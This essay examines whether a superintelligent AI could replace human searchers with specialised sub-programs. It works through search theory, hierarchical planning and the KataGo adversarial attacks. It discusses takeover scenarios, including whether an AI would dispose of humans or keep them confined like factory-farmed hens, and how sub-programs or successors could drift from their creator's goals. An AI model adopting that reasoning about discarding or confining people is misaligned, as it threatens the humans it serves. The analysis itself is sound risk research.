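# Whether an AI could create specialised sub-programs to search what it overlooks, and what this shows about delegation

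## The claim, the argument it answers, and its four premises

Writers on the risks of advanced AI have long debated whether a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans in nearly every field, would have a practical reason to keep humans around. Some argue that it would, because it would need something only humans supply, but they disagree about what. *AI Needs Us?*, an online essay, argues that it would need information, because human society is too complex to predict without watching it. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, by Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, cites option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open, since an AI that kills humanity today might have discovered a use for it later. *Message to Any Future AI* collects several such reasons in a text for a future machine to read.

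Another argument in this family is that different minds look for solutions to problems in different places, so even a very capable AI would do better with humans than without them. A common reply is that the AI could create smaller, specialised programs to search whatever it had neglected. This reply combines four separate claims, some of which are much easier to accept than others.

### The argument from diverse minds

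The everyday form of the argument starts with groups of people. According to Edge's *Another Kind Of Diversity*, a diverse group brings many perspectives to a hard problem, and AIs could add more. Goldberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, makes a similar case for what he calls Multiplicity, in which groups of people and machines work together, and contrasts it with a Singularity, in which one superior intelligence stands apart. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reports the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen's stronger view that social systems of many minds always outmatch an individual intelligence, so a stand-alone computer is very unlikely to become superintelligent.

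The argument is easier to assess in the vocabulary of search, which I introduce here with the example of a baker who wants a better loaf. Suppose she can choose among 5 flours, 20 amounts of water, 10 amounts of salt, 24 rising times and 10 oven temperatures. That makes 5 × 20 × 10 × 24 × 10 = 240,000 recipes, and the set of all of them is her search space. A region is a part of the space whose recipes resemble one another, such as the 48,000 that use rye flour. Baking and tasting one loaf is one evaluation, and search effort is measured in evaluations. At one loaf a day, she would need about 657 years to try the whole space, so she samples it. She can bake a loaf or two from each of many regions, or she can do a fine-grained search, such as choosing rye, fixing the water and oven temperature, and baking all 240 combinations of salt and rising time.

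She can miss a good loaf because she never gets round to its region. She can also miss it because her teachers taught her that dense bread is failed bread, so she bakes a dense rye and rates it poorly. Dense rye is then a blind spot, and more baking will not reveal it because the fault lies in how she judges loaves.

For an AI, the candidates might be proofs, drugs or plans. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as the ability to hit small targets in large search spaces, such as finding the very improbable arrangement of atoms that makes up a car.

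The serious version of the diversity argument is about blind spots, while the weak version is only that many minds produce more than one, which a superintelligence with enough computers can match. Any system works from a model of the world that leaves things out. Its confidence is a poor guide to where the omissions matter, because that confidence comes from the same model, and any extra data it generates from the model will tend to share the model's errors. Humans were shaped by evolution, culture and individual lives, none of which depended on the AI. When humans find something good where the AI expected nothing, they expose an error that it may have had no way to find alone.

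Most of these steps appear in a blog post, *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* (2026), which carries little authority but puts the case clearly. Morris (2025) adds a step in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, arguing that gaining knowledge is a precondition for pursuing any goal, however trivial. If she is right, the argument applies even to an AI that is neither curious nor kind.

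The two sets of errors may not be fully independent, however. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a paper on automated research, points out that most current models learn mainly from text, data and programs that humans produced, and that they absorb human omissions and fashions along with the knowledge. To that extent, humans and machines share blind spots, and humans are a poor check on the errors that machines inherited from them. The argument is stronger for an AI whose thinking has moved far from its human sources.

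It would also no longer hold, as the blog post concedes, if an AI could simulate humans faithfully with negligible resources, because the AI would not need living ones. *AI Needs Us?* doubts that this will ever be possible, because the only way to learn the outcome of some complex processes is to let them run. That may be right, but an unpredictable process can still produce nothing of value. A commenter on the essay observes that, by the same reasoning, an AI that wanted to learn would have to build ever larger computers to calculate digits of pi. The essay also values humans mainly as something to study, and no sub-program can replace humans if the AI wants facts about them. The reply attacks the diversity argument, which says that humans would help to find things that have nothing to do with humans.

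### The reply

The closest published version is in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. One page, *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, grants for the sake of argument that diverse perspectives would help even a superintelligence. It denies that humans are the best source of them, because a superintelligence could design AI minds that are far more diverse than humans and use less energy. The page also mentions that a human paired with an AI now plays chess worse than the AI alone. But the AI is already the stronger player overall, so the example is weak evidence about what happens in regions that a machine neglects.

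An older answer relies on copies instead of new designs. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply to Heylighen that even if single minds need a society to make progress, an AI could copy itself, and copies that communicate perfectly might be better understood as parts of a whole than as individuals. Copying provides many minds but not variety, because a thousand copies of the baker would bake more loaves and still mark down every dense one.

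The version with specialised sub-programs seems to have no standard published statement. It is narrower than the supplement's version, since it concerns programs rather than minds, and neglected regions rather than diversity in general. This helps in one respect, because a small program should need fewer resources than a mind, and variety does not require a population of rival minds. *The Open Agency Model* describes systems in which generative models produce diverse proposals, diverse critics help to select among them, and other agents carry them out. But the narrower version also requires something to decide which regions deserve a program, and the obvious candidate is the system that neglected them.

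### The four premises

Call the system that makes a sub-program and gives it a task the creator. The reply then comes apart as follows.

1. Gaps: a capable creator leaves regions unexamined that hold things useful to its goal.
2. Coverage: specialised sub-programs would find those things.
3. Cost: making, instructing, running and checking the sub-programs costs less than they return, and less than relying on anyone else.
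4. Fidelity: the sub-programs return what serves the creator's goal, and not merely what fits the letter of its instructions.

The diversity argument and the reply both assume Gaps, because without gaps humans would have nothing to add and sub-programs would have nothing to find. One commenter on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, writing in the role of the AI, rejects this premise, arguing that the AI will in time become "effectively capable of thinking of everything", so its present uncertainty will not protect humans for long. This objection depends largely on how much time the AI would need, since even the baker would get through all her recipes in 657 years.

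The supplement's claim about range, that possible AI minds vary far more than human ones, is plausible, but coverage requires more. The creator must also pick designs from that range that succeed where it fails, without knowing where it fails. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* gives the reply some support. It says that diversity does not come automatically with AI, but that designers can build it in through different architectures, training data and ways of representing knowledge, and through independent searches of the space of hypotheses. A superintelligence could presumably do the same, though whether the resulting designs would reach the regions it overlooks is an empirical question.

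The Cost premise compares a sub-program with humans and with the creator doing the search itself, and the published discussion is mostly about the comparison with humans. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, also from the supplement, argues that almost any aim can be achieved more efficiently with something other than free and healthy people. Even if that is true, a sub-program may not be worth creating, because the creator could have used the same computing power for its own search. An essay from the Foresight Institute discusses whether one big brain or two small ones would be the more effective use of the same resources. It says that evolution at some point typically picks many smaller brains, but that the balance may shift on other hardware.

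Fidelity is an odd premise for people who worry about AI to grant without argument. Sotala and Yampolskiy survey the danger that AIs may come to act in ways their creators did not intend. A superintelligence that builds searchers is also a creator, so it faces the same danger. It may be a much better engineer than humans and may understand its own goal more exactly, but a defender of the reply has to argue for both claims.

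Satisfying one premise can also make another harder to satisfy. The essay on Edge distinguishes "Close AIs", which think more or less as humans do, from "Far AIs", which think in ways that humans cannot fathom. If the same distinction is drawn relative to the AI that creates the sub-programs, far sub-programs should offer the most coverage, but their findings are the hardest for the creator to check. A gain in Coverage may therefore require more effort or weaken Fidelity.

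How many of the premises someone has to defend depends on the conclusion.

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Sub-programs could find something that their creator missed | Gaps and Coverage |
| A creator would gain by making them | Gaps, Coverage, Fidelity, and a return above their cost |
| A creator would do better with them than with human searchers | All four, including the comparison with humans |
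| A creator will try making them | Only that the creator expects to gain, rightly or wrongly |
| Humans have nothing to add as searchers | All four, with sub-programs that find everything humans would; or no gaps at all |

The fourth row matters most for safety. A creator that is wrong about Fidelity may still launch the sub-programs, and they will then search for something other than what it created them to find.

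The table does not include the claim that the AI would dispose of humans. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* holds that people would survive alongside a superintelligence only if they stayed useful to it or it cared about them. The reply, if it succeeds, removes one way for humans to be useful, but even if it fails, humans have gained less than they might hope. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* gives the example of factory farms. People have no cheaper way to get eggs than from hens, and they keep the hens in miserable conditions because those are the cheapest. A defender of the diversity argument can answer that confined and selectively bred humans would lose the independent lives that made them worth consulting. That seems right, but it protects only as much freedom as the search requires.

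### Routine, sub-agent, copy and successor

The reply says that the AI could *simply* create what it needs. How believable that is depends on what it creates.

A fixed routine follows steps the creator set in advance. For the baker, it is a list of 240 rye loaves to bake and score. In *Continuum of Autonomy*, Humphrys puts such programs at the least autonomous end of a scale. The designer does the most work there and has to imagine every design, but runs less risk that nothing will emerge and can more easily analyse and explain the solution. The word "simply" is fair for a routine, because computers run such lists all the time and a program that chooses nothing has little room to depart from its instructions. A routine is weak on Coverage, however. If it scores loaves by the baker's own standard, it will fill gaps that come from lack of effort, but it will mark down the dense rye just as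 she does.

A sub-agent receives a task and chooses its own steps, like an apprentice told to bring the baker a good rye loaf. The apprentice may try a method that was not on the baker's list. He may also buy a loaf from the shop next door, which satisfies the instruction but teaches the baker nothing about baking. The creator therefore has to word the task well and check the result, which takes more effort than the word "simply" suggests.

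Copying the creator requires no design work, and a copy starts with the creator's goals, except any that refer to their holder ("keep me running" refers to a different machine in each). But the copy also starts with all of the creator's blind spots, so copying is a good way to get more evaluations but a poor answer to the serious version of the diversity argument.

A successor takes the creator's place. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the best-known case, the intelligence explosion, in which one AI designs a smarter one, which designs a smarter one still. With a routine or a sub-agent, the creator can throw away a bad result and stop the program. After it has handed over to a successor it can do neither, so a mistake in passing on the goal stays uncorrected unless the successor chooses to correct it. If the baker sells her shop to someone more gifted, the new owner may discover the dense rye,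 or may decide to sell cakes. Creating a successor is not simple, and the reply does not strictly need it, since it mentions only smaller programs. But blind spots push the creator towards it. If the fault lies in how the creator judges candidates, it will reject the best finds of any searcher that reports to it, so it has to hand over some of the judging as well.

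## Why a capable system leaves parts of a search space unexamined

A capable creator will leave regions unexamined, because no system can test every candidate in a large search space. The Gaps premise also requires those regions to contain something useful to the creator, and whether they do depends a good deal on why the creator left them unexamined. The baker neglects recipes for three reasons. She has no time to try most of them. She could bake a nearly saltless loaf in her hottest oven, but she expects it to waste the flour. She passes over dense rye because it is her blind spot.

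A baker might leave some breads untried because she is short of time, and more ovens would help with that. She might skip a saltless loaf because she expects it to be bad, which needs no remedy if she is right. She might also skip dense rye because of how she judges bread, in which case someone who judges it differently would need to try it. The claim that an AI would "miss things" can mean any of these, and the case for creating a sub-program is different in each.

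### When one more evaluation is worth making

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the classic account of when a machine should stop thinking in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treated each step of computation as an action that costs something, usually time, and that pays off only by improving what the machine does afterwards. The value of a computation is the expected improvement minus the cost. For a searcher that will use the best candidate it has found, this means making one more evaluation only if

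E[max(X − b, 0)] > c

where b is the value of the best candidate so far, X is the unknown value of the next one, c is the cost of testing it, and E is the average over what the searcher believes X might be. The formula counts a bad result as zero because the searcher can keep what it already had.

Suppose a baker's best loaf scores 80 points, and she thinks an untried recipe has a one-in-ten chance of scoring 90 and will otherwise score below 80. The expected improvement is 0.1 × (90 − 80) = 1 point, so she should try the recipe only if the flour and the day's work are worth less than 1 point to her. A capable system that follows this rule will deliberately leave most of a large space unexamined, and it will usually be right to do so.

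If a system leaves a region unexamined because searching it isn't worth the resources, handing the search to a sub-program doesn't by itself make it worthwhile. A sub-program helps only if it reduces the resources needed for each evaluation, which depends on how much the sub-program itself uses, or if the system misjudged whether the region was worth searching.

Always trying the option with the highest expected improvement gives a searcher little protection against its own wrong estimates, because the expectation is calculated from the searcher's beliefs. Suppose a baker's best recipe scores 80, and she gives dense rye a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring 90. The expected improvement is a hundredth of a point, so she never bakes it and never learns whether customers would love it. Overrating a recipe is easier to correct, because she bakes it and sees that it scores lower than she expected.

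A searcher can also neglect options because of how it applies the rule. The version above looks only one evaluation ahead, a simplification that Russell and Wefald recognised. If no single loaf could change the baker's mind about sourdough but a dozen could, she will skip a series worth baking if she judges loaves one at a time. Working out the value of a computation also takes computation, so a real machine has to rely on rough estimates. Better planning would fix both problems.

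### A thousand regions

Even a system with sound judgement can miss much of a search space. Suppose the space has 1,000 regions of 10,000 candidates each, and the system can run 100,000 evaluations, enough to test 1% of the ten million candidates. It uses 10,000 evaluations to sample ten candidates from every region, and the remaining 90,000 to search the nine most promising regions fully.

Now suppose that one of the other 991 regions holds 10 excellent candidates. Each sample from that region has a 99.9% chance of missing them, so the chance that all ten samples miss is about 0.999¹⁰, or 99%. On that evidence, the system reasonably dismisses the region. It would need about 670 samples for an even chance of finding at least one excellent candidate, and taking 670 from every region would require 670,000 evaluations, nearly seven times its budget.

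The system leaves this region unexamined because it has too few evaluations, and sub-programs that draw on the same budget do not add any. The region is not a blind spot, because the system would recognise an excellent candidate there if it tested one, and more effort of the same kind would find it.

The plan may not be a good one, either. If only one region is any good and the ten samples don't indicate what surrounds them, the plan finds an excellent candidate about 2% of the time. Taking 100 samples from every region would find one about 10% of the time with the same amount of searching. Searching nine regions fully makes sense only if a region with promising samples probably has something better nearby. Most practical search relies on some assumption of this kind.

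### Two arguments from general theorems

David Wolpert and William Macready studied what happens without any such assumption in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They considered every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates. Averaged over all of these assignments, they proved, any two search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well. In symbols,

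Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over every assignment f, m is the number of evaluations, a₁ and a₂ are the two methods, and d is the series of scores that a method obtains. One method could be a careful refinement of the best result so far and the other could be picking at random.

Suppose a baker has three recipes, each either good or bad, which makes eight possible combinations. She tries one and finds it good. Four combinations remain, and each untried recipe is good in two of them and bad in the other two, so her result doesn't help her choose which to bake next.

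Averaged over every possible assignment of outcomes to options, a team of humans and an AI does no better than the AI alone, and neither does an AI with a thousand sub-programs, because each is also a search method. The average therefore doesn't show that every AI must have gaps that somebody else could fill. Nearly all of these assignments have no pattern, so adding a pinch of salt to a good bread recipe could have any effect, and the space can't be usefully divided into regions. Real searches for bread recipes, drugs or proofs have structure, and a method that exploits it can do better on them. The same method does worse on patternless problems, but hardly anyone needs to solve those.

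Another argument about the limits of AI comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. The writer Ramez Naam, among others, argues that interesting problems grow so much harder with size that greater intelligence brings rapidly diminishing returns. The independent essayist Gwern Branwen responds in *Complexity no Bar to AI* by pointing out that many of the discouraging results concern a general method that must find the exact best answer in the worst case, and that an AI can often drop one of those requirements. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Researchers have solved cases with up to 85,900 cities, and for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities they have found a route within 0.0474% of the best possible.

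Branwen adds that an AI can acquire more hardware and that small advantages accumulate. He calculates that a chess program that wins 94% of its games against the best human would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. He concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent.

A capable system can still leave parts of a search space unexamined, though perhaps not valuable ones. Branwen notes that gaining the last fraction of a percentage point can take enormous amounts of computation. On problems like the travelling salesman problem, the solutions a good searcher misses for lack of computation may therefore be only slightly better than the one it has. His essay also offers some support for specialised sub-programs. Sorting a list of n items by comparing them takes on the order of n log n steps, while a method built only for certain kinds of data, such as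 numbers, can take roughly n. A specialised program can therefore make it practical to search some regions that would otherwise take too much computation.

### KataGo's blind spot

The best-documented gap in a superhuman system is in KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, and limited computing power does not explain it. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then looks ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits, each roughly one evaluation of a position.

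Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but could not see the numbers inside the network. It started with random play and faced stronger versions of KataGo as it improved.

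The first attacker won by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It beat KataGo in 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without search. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained another attacker, which steers KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

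More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most games. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. In the lost games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often revised the estimate only one move before it lost the ring. This closely fits the definition of a blind spot, except that a very large amount of extra search does reveal a little of it.

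The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, an enormous advantage. Yet people had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. A specialised program found it, which supports the reply. But humans built that program, and the rules of Go, not KataGo's faulty judgement, decided who had won.

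### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's blind spot matters more because training on examples of the attack did not fully remove it. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move.

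Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others. They trained KataGo over nine rounds, in each of which it learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat it. They also built a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's network was convolutional, so it built up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. David Wu, KataGo's creator, had suggested that it learned a local way of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. Newly trained attackers defeated all three repairs.

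| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The researchers trained some attackers harder than others, so the rows do not show how the repairs rank. The attacker with the 42% win rate used 26% as much computing power as the program it beat. Another used less than 5% as much and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096, so the arms race did give some protection.

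Every attack in the table uses some form of ring. The variations make little difference to a human defender, but KataGo did not apply what it had learned from one to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program whose only opponent has the same strength and reasoning may never explore the positions that would expose its errors. They do not rule out that deep learning has a more general fault, or that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

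*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The network cut the attack's probability of success from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had provided. However, those games came from an existing attacker, and Tseng and colleagues found that it is easy to defend against a known attack. A harder test is to train a new attacker against the new network.

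In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed exploitability among the imperfections of programs like KataGo. The KataGo project has since released a transformer-based network. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis and so has an interest in the matter, reports that the network misreads complicated fights less often. That may well be true, but the vision transformer's record is a reason not to assume that the blind spot has gone. There seems to be no published attempt to train a new attacker against the new network.

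Even the best human needs a head start to beat KataGo in a normal game. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He had studied KataGo for months, and said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating it consistently even with that advantage. The newspaper's account of the deciding game describes calm play for territory and does not mention a ring. A researcher who knew about the ring, however, could once give KataGo a nine-stone head start and still win.

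### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that people should expect this kind of unevenness from AI in general. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Since there are very many kinds of goal and environment, and no principled way to weight them, they deny that intelligence is a single scale on which a system overtakes humans at every task at once. They expect a machine whose architecture and history are so unlike a human's to have a "strange intelligence", with superhuman insight in some areas and, sometimes in the same field, errors that few people would make.

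They hold that every intelligent system has blind spots, such as optical illusions in humans. A bizarre mistake therefore does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than an illusion shows that a person does. They also expect humans to keep some advantages as long as human and machine architectures differ.

If they are right, greater capability alone does not eliminate blind spots, which supports the Gaps premise. But their argument does not show how large the remaining blind spots would be in a system far more capable than present ones, or whether they would contain anything valuable.

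The KataGo case does not settle that question either. The attack exploits KataGo's tendency to overrate its own rings, whereas the diversity argument is about good candidates that a system underrates. The two errors probably occur together here, since a program that treats rings as safe should also overlook chances to capture an opponent's. But dangerous rings seem to be rare unless someone sets out to make them, or KataGo's training would probably have exposed the weakness. The weakness therefore did KataGo little harm for years, and a creator with a similar one would gain little by sending a sub-program to explore it unless an opponent might find it first.

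## How dividing a search into subgoals saves effort, and what it can lose

A creator that is short of evaluations can gain a great deal by reducing the number it needs, but nothing by sharing the same number among sub-programs. Hierarchical search is one way to reduce that number. The searcher first chooses subgoals, which are states that lead towards the goal, and then looks for the steps from each one to the next. A creator could give each stretch between subgoals to a separate sub-program, but a single program that searched the stretches in turn would make the same saving, because the saving comes from dividing the search.

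### One long search or several short ones

A thief facing a lock with twelve dials of ten digits each may have to try a million million (10¹²) combinations if she learns nothing until every dial is right. If the lock clicks whenever a group of three neighbouring dials is right, she needs at most 1,000 tries for each of the four groups, or 4,000 in all. Getting each group right is a subgoal, and she hears a click when she reaches it.

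Planning problems are similar, with actions in place of digits. If a searcher has b choices at each step and the solution is n steps long, a blind search, which has no information about which steps lead towards the goal, examines on the order of bⁿ sequences. The computer scientist Richard Korf analysed the effect of subgoals in 1987. Bergmann and Wilke, in *Building and Refining Abstract Planning Cases by Change of Representation Language*, summarise his result. If subgoals split the solution into k independent stretches of n₁, n₂, …, n_k steps, the cost falls to the order of

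b^(n₁) + b^(n₂) + … + b^(n_k)

where the lengths of the stretches add up to n. With b = 10 and n = 12, four stretches of three steps cost 4 × 10³ = 4,000.

The longest stretch takes most of the effort, so dividing a search saves the most when the stretches are about equal. It also saves more on larger problems. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* shows that, under suitable assumptions, the effort can grow in proportion to the length of the solution instead of exponentially. With stretches of three steps, going from a twelve-step solution to a twenty-four-step one raises the effort from 4,000 tries to 8,000, while blind search goes from 10¹² to 10²⁴.

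### Guessing the subgoals

The thief can tell from her lock when a group is right, but a searcher usually has to propose subgoals without knowing whether it can reach them all. If only one proposed set in 100 works, the searcher needs 100 proposals on average. If testing each one takes the full 4,000 evaluations, the expected total is 400,000. Blind search would still take 2.5 million times as many. Making the proposals takes effort too, but even 1,000 evaluations for each would only raise the total to 500,000.

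Planning programs often get their subgoals by abstraction. The program ignores some details of the problem, solves the simpler version, and uses the intermediate states of that rough plan as subgoals for the full problem. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, describe experiments with two such planners, Abstrips and AbTweak. Abstraction made the planners more efficient only when they could complete most of their rough plans, and sometimes made them less efficient.

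That result sounds much less encouraging than the one-in-100 example, probably because the two differ in the number of levels. In *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* (1992), Bacchus and Yang modelled a planner that adds detail in several rounds, and found that abstraction helps a lot when the chance of completing a rough plan is either very high or very low, but not necessarily in between. When the chance is high, the planner rarely has to start again, and when it is low, most bad plans fail early, before the planner has done much work on them. In the middle range, a bad plan can survive several rounds and fail only at the most detailed one, where the most work is wasted. The one-in-100 example has a single level, so the work wasted on a failed proposal never exceeds 4,000.

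### Subgoals that interfere with one another

Korf's formula also requires the stretches to be independent. If the right steps in one stretch depend on the steps taken in another, the searcher has to solve the two together. The table shows how quickly this reduces the saving in the twelve-step example.

| How the search divides | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| No subgoals | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| One stretch of nine steps and three of one | 1,000,000,030 |
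| Two stretches of six | 2,000,000 |
| Four stretches of three, two of which interact | 1,002,000 |
| Four stretches of three, but only one proposal in 100 works | 400,000 |
| Four independent stretches of three | 4,000 |

Some interference is manageable. People solving a Rubik's Cube often disturb pieces they have already placed, but they use memorised sequences of turns that put those pieces back by the end. Planning researchers call such a sequence a macro-operator, or macro. *A Formal Framework for Speedup Learning from Problems and Solutions* sets out Korf's theory of when macros suffice. In the easiest problems, a move's effect on a feature depends on that feature alone. Korf also covered a wider class, in which the searcher can order the features so that a move's effect on each one depends only on that feature and earlier ones. For these problems, under one further condition, a complete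 table of macros gives a solution from any starting position without backtracking.

A macro is a fixed routine, the simplest kind of sub-program, but even a macro can add more work than it saves. Suppose a searcher with ten possible moves adds five macros of three moves each. If a sequence of four macros solves a twelve-step problem, the searcher has to consider about 15⁴, or 51,000, sequences instead of 10¹². If none of the macros helps, the searcher still has 15 options at every step, and the number of sequences rises to about 130 times what it was. Macros can also slow down the work on each state. *Macro-FF* (2011) reports that adding them to a planner as new operators significantly increased the time per state in two of the test domains.

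Dividing a map into parts can reduce the work of planning routes for several robots. *Exploiting Subgraph Structure in Multi-Robot Path Planning* (Ryan, 2011) uses an example with three robots on a map of 18 locations, which gives 4,896 possible arrangements. The map consists of three narrow dead ends where robots cannot pass one another, so the last one in must be the first out. A planner therefore needs to track only which robots are in each dead end and in what order, which leaves 60 possibilities. Ryan proved that the method finds a plan whenever one exists, though the plan may be longer than necessary.

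Planning a route for each robot separately and then resolving the conflicts is also fast, but it can fail to find a solution even when one exists. One robot may have to leave its own best route to let another pass, and planning for that robot alone doesn't account for this.

### How abstraction can make matters worse

Good subgoals can be hard to find even in tiny problems. Bergmann and Wilke give an example that amounts to three switches that all start off, where the goal is to have only the third on. Each switch moves only when the other two are in certain positions, and the solution takes five moves. A planner that ignores one of the switches and the restrictions it imposes will conclude that flipping the third switch once is enough. That rough plan has no intermediate states, so it supplies no subgoals, and the full search is as long as before.

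In another of their examples, the planner has to raise a number from 0 to 8 in steps of one. The number is the only fact in the problem, so the planner can't simplify the problem by ignoring some facts and keeping others. Dividing the numbers into low, medium and high would produce two searches of four steps, but those categories are not in the original description. Bergmann and Wilke conclude that useful abstraction often needs new terms, which somebody has to supply. A creator that neglects a region because it lacks the concepts to describe it would have the same difficulty dividing the search there.

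Bad subgoals can also make a plan far longer than necessary. Backstrom and Jonsson (1995), in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, give a problem that can be pictured as a row of switches in pairs. All the switches start off, and the last pair must end up on. The first switch of a pair turns on only while both switches of the previous pair are on, and the second only while both are off. The quick solution is to turn on the second switch of the last pair, then the previous pair, then the remaining switch. With 20 switches this takes 20 moves. A hierarchy that makes the planner deal with the first switch before the second forces it to turn the previous pair on and then off again. The same happens at each earlier pair, so the number of moves roughly doubles with every pair and the plan takes 2,046 moves.

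Both hierarchies in this example let the planner complete every rough plan, so backtracking is not the cause. Backstrom and Jonsson show that an ordinary planner with no hierarchy solves the problem efficiently using a simple rule of thumb. They also looked at a standard program that generates hierarchies automatically. Finding which of its possible hierarchies leads to the shortest plan is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

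Worst cases like this may be uncommon. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner show that many standard test problems are easy even for a blind search if the goal is a single fact. Their planner splits larger goals into single facts and uses the same blind search to choose the split and to solve the parts. But test problems that people designed may divide more neatly than the regions a superintelligence would neglect.

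### Choosing subgoals by what they cost

If a bad division can be worse than none, a searcher needs some way to judge divisions in advance. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs*, propose that people choose subgoals that reduce the effort of planning. In their example, someone who has not been to the post office for months wants to walk there from work. She plans a route to a café she knows well, and then from the café to the post office.

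In tests on small grids, breadth-first search visited 49 squares without a subgoal and 26 with the best one. This method checks every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on. A*, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to try promising squares first, went from 28 squares to 13.

These savings are far smaller than Korf's formula might suggest. The formula counts every sequence of steps as leading somewhere new, but on a grid many routes lead to the same square. Doubling the distance roughly quadruples the number of squares within reach, so two searches of half the length cover about half as much ground as one full search. The counts also leave out the work of choosing the subgoal. Correa and colleagues calculated how much searching it takes to get between every pair of squares, which is far more work than a single trip could save. They assume that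 people reuse a small set of subgoals for many trips, as a commuter does with a familiar station. A creator would likewise have more reason to divide a type of problem it expects to meet often.

The later version of the theory, which Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) set out in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, scores each leg of a journey from a state s to a subgoal z as

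R(s, z) = E[−|π| − t]

where |π| is the number of states in the plan, t is the time the search method takes to find it, and E is the average over the plans and times that the method might produce. The best set of subgoals has the highest total score, averaged over all the journeys someone might have to make.

Because t depends on the search method, a subgoal that helps one method can hinder another. In the 2022 example, a subgoal halfway to the destination helps breadth-first search but makes a random walk worse, because a random walker will probably reach the goal without passing through the subgoal. If three rooms each have a door to the other two, someone who wanders at random from room A takes two moves on average to reach room C. If she has to visit room B first, she takes two moves on average to reach B and two more to reach C.

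Subgoals don't always help. In one network from an earlier experiment, people overwhelmingly picked the places that linked its two halves as the most useful bus stops, but under the 2020 model, planning with subgoals was no better than planning without them. In general, though, people seem to follow the theory fairly well. The 2022 study analysed 11,117 networks and tested 806 people on 30 of them. Their choices fitted the theory better than the two rival accounts of what an ideal planner would do, but they fitted a simple rule even better, which is to choose places that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places. This suggests that a creator can often find good subgoals with a rule that takes little computation, at least when the searcher has a map.

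### What puzzles show about when subgoals help

Most of these results concern small or artificial problems. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (Zawalski, Góral and colleagues, 2024) compared subgoal searches with step-by-step ones on the Rubik's Cube, sliding-tile puzzles, the box-pushing game Sokoban and proofs of mathematical inequalities. The programs learned to imitate about 500,000 solutions for each kind of problem. They all used the same value function, a learned estimate of how far a state is from the goal, but the subgoal searches also had a component that proposed states several steps ahead.

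The researchers counted every state that a program visited, including those between subgoals. Some earlier studies had counted only the subgoals, which understated the effort hierarchical search takes. On the full count, hierarchical search had no general advantage. It did much better when the training solutions came from several different solvers, but this advantage disappeared when they came from one.

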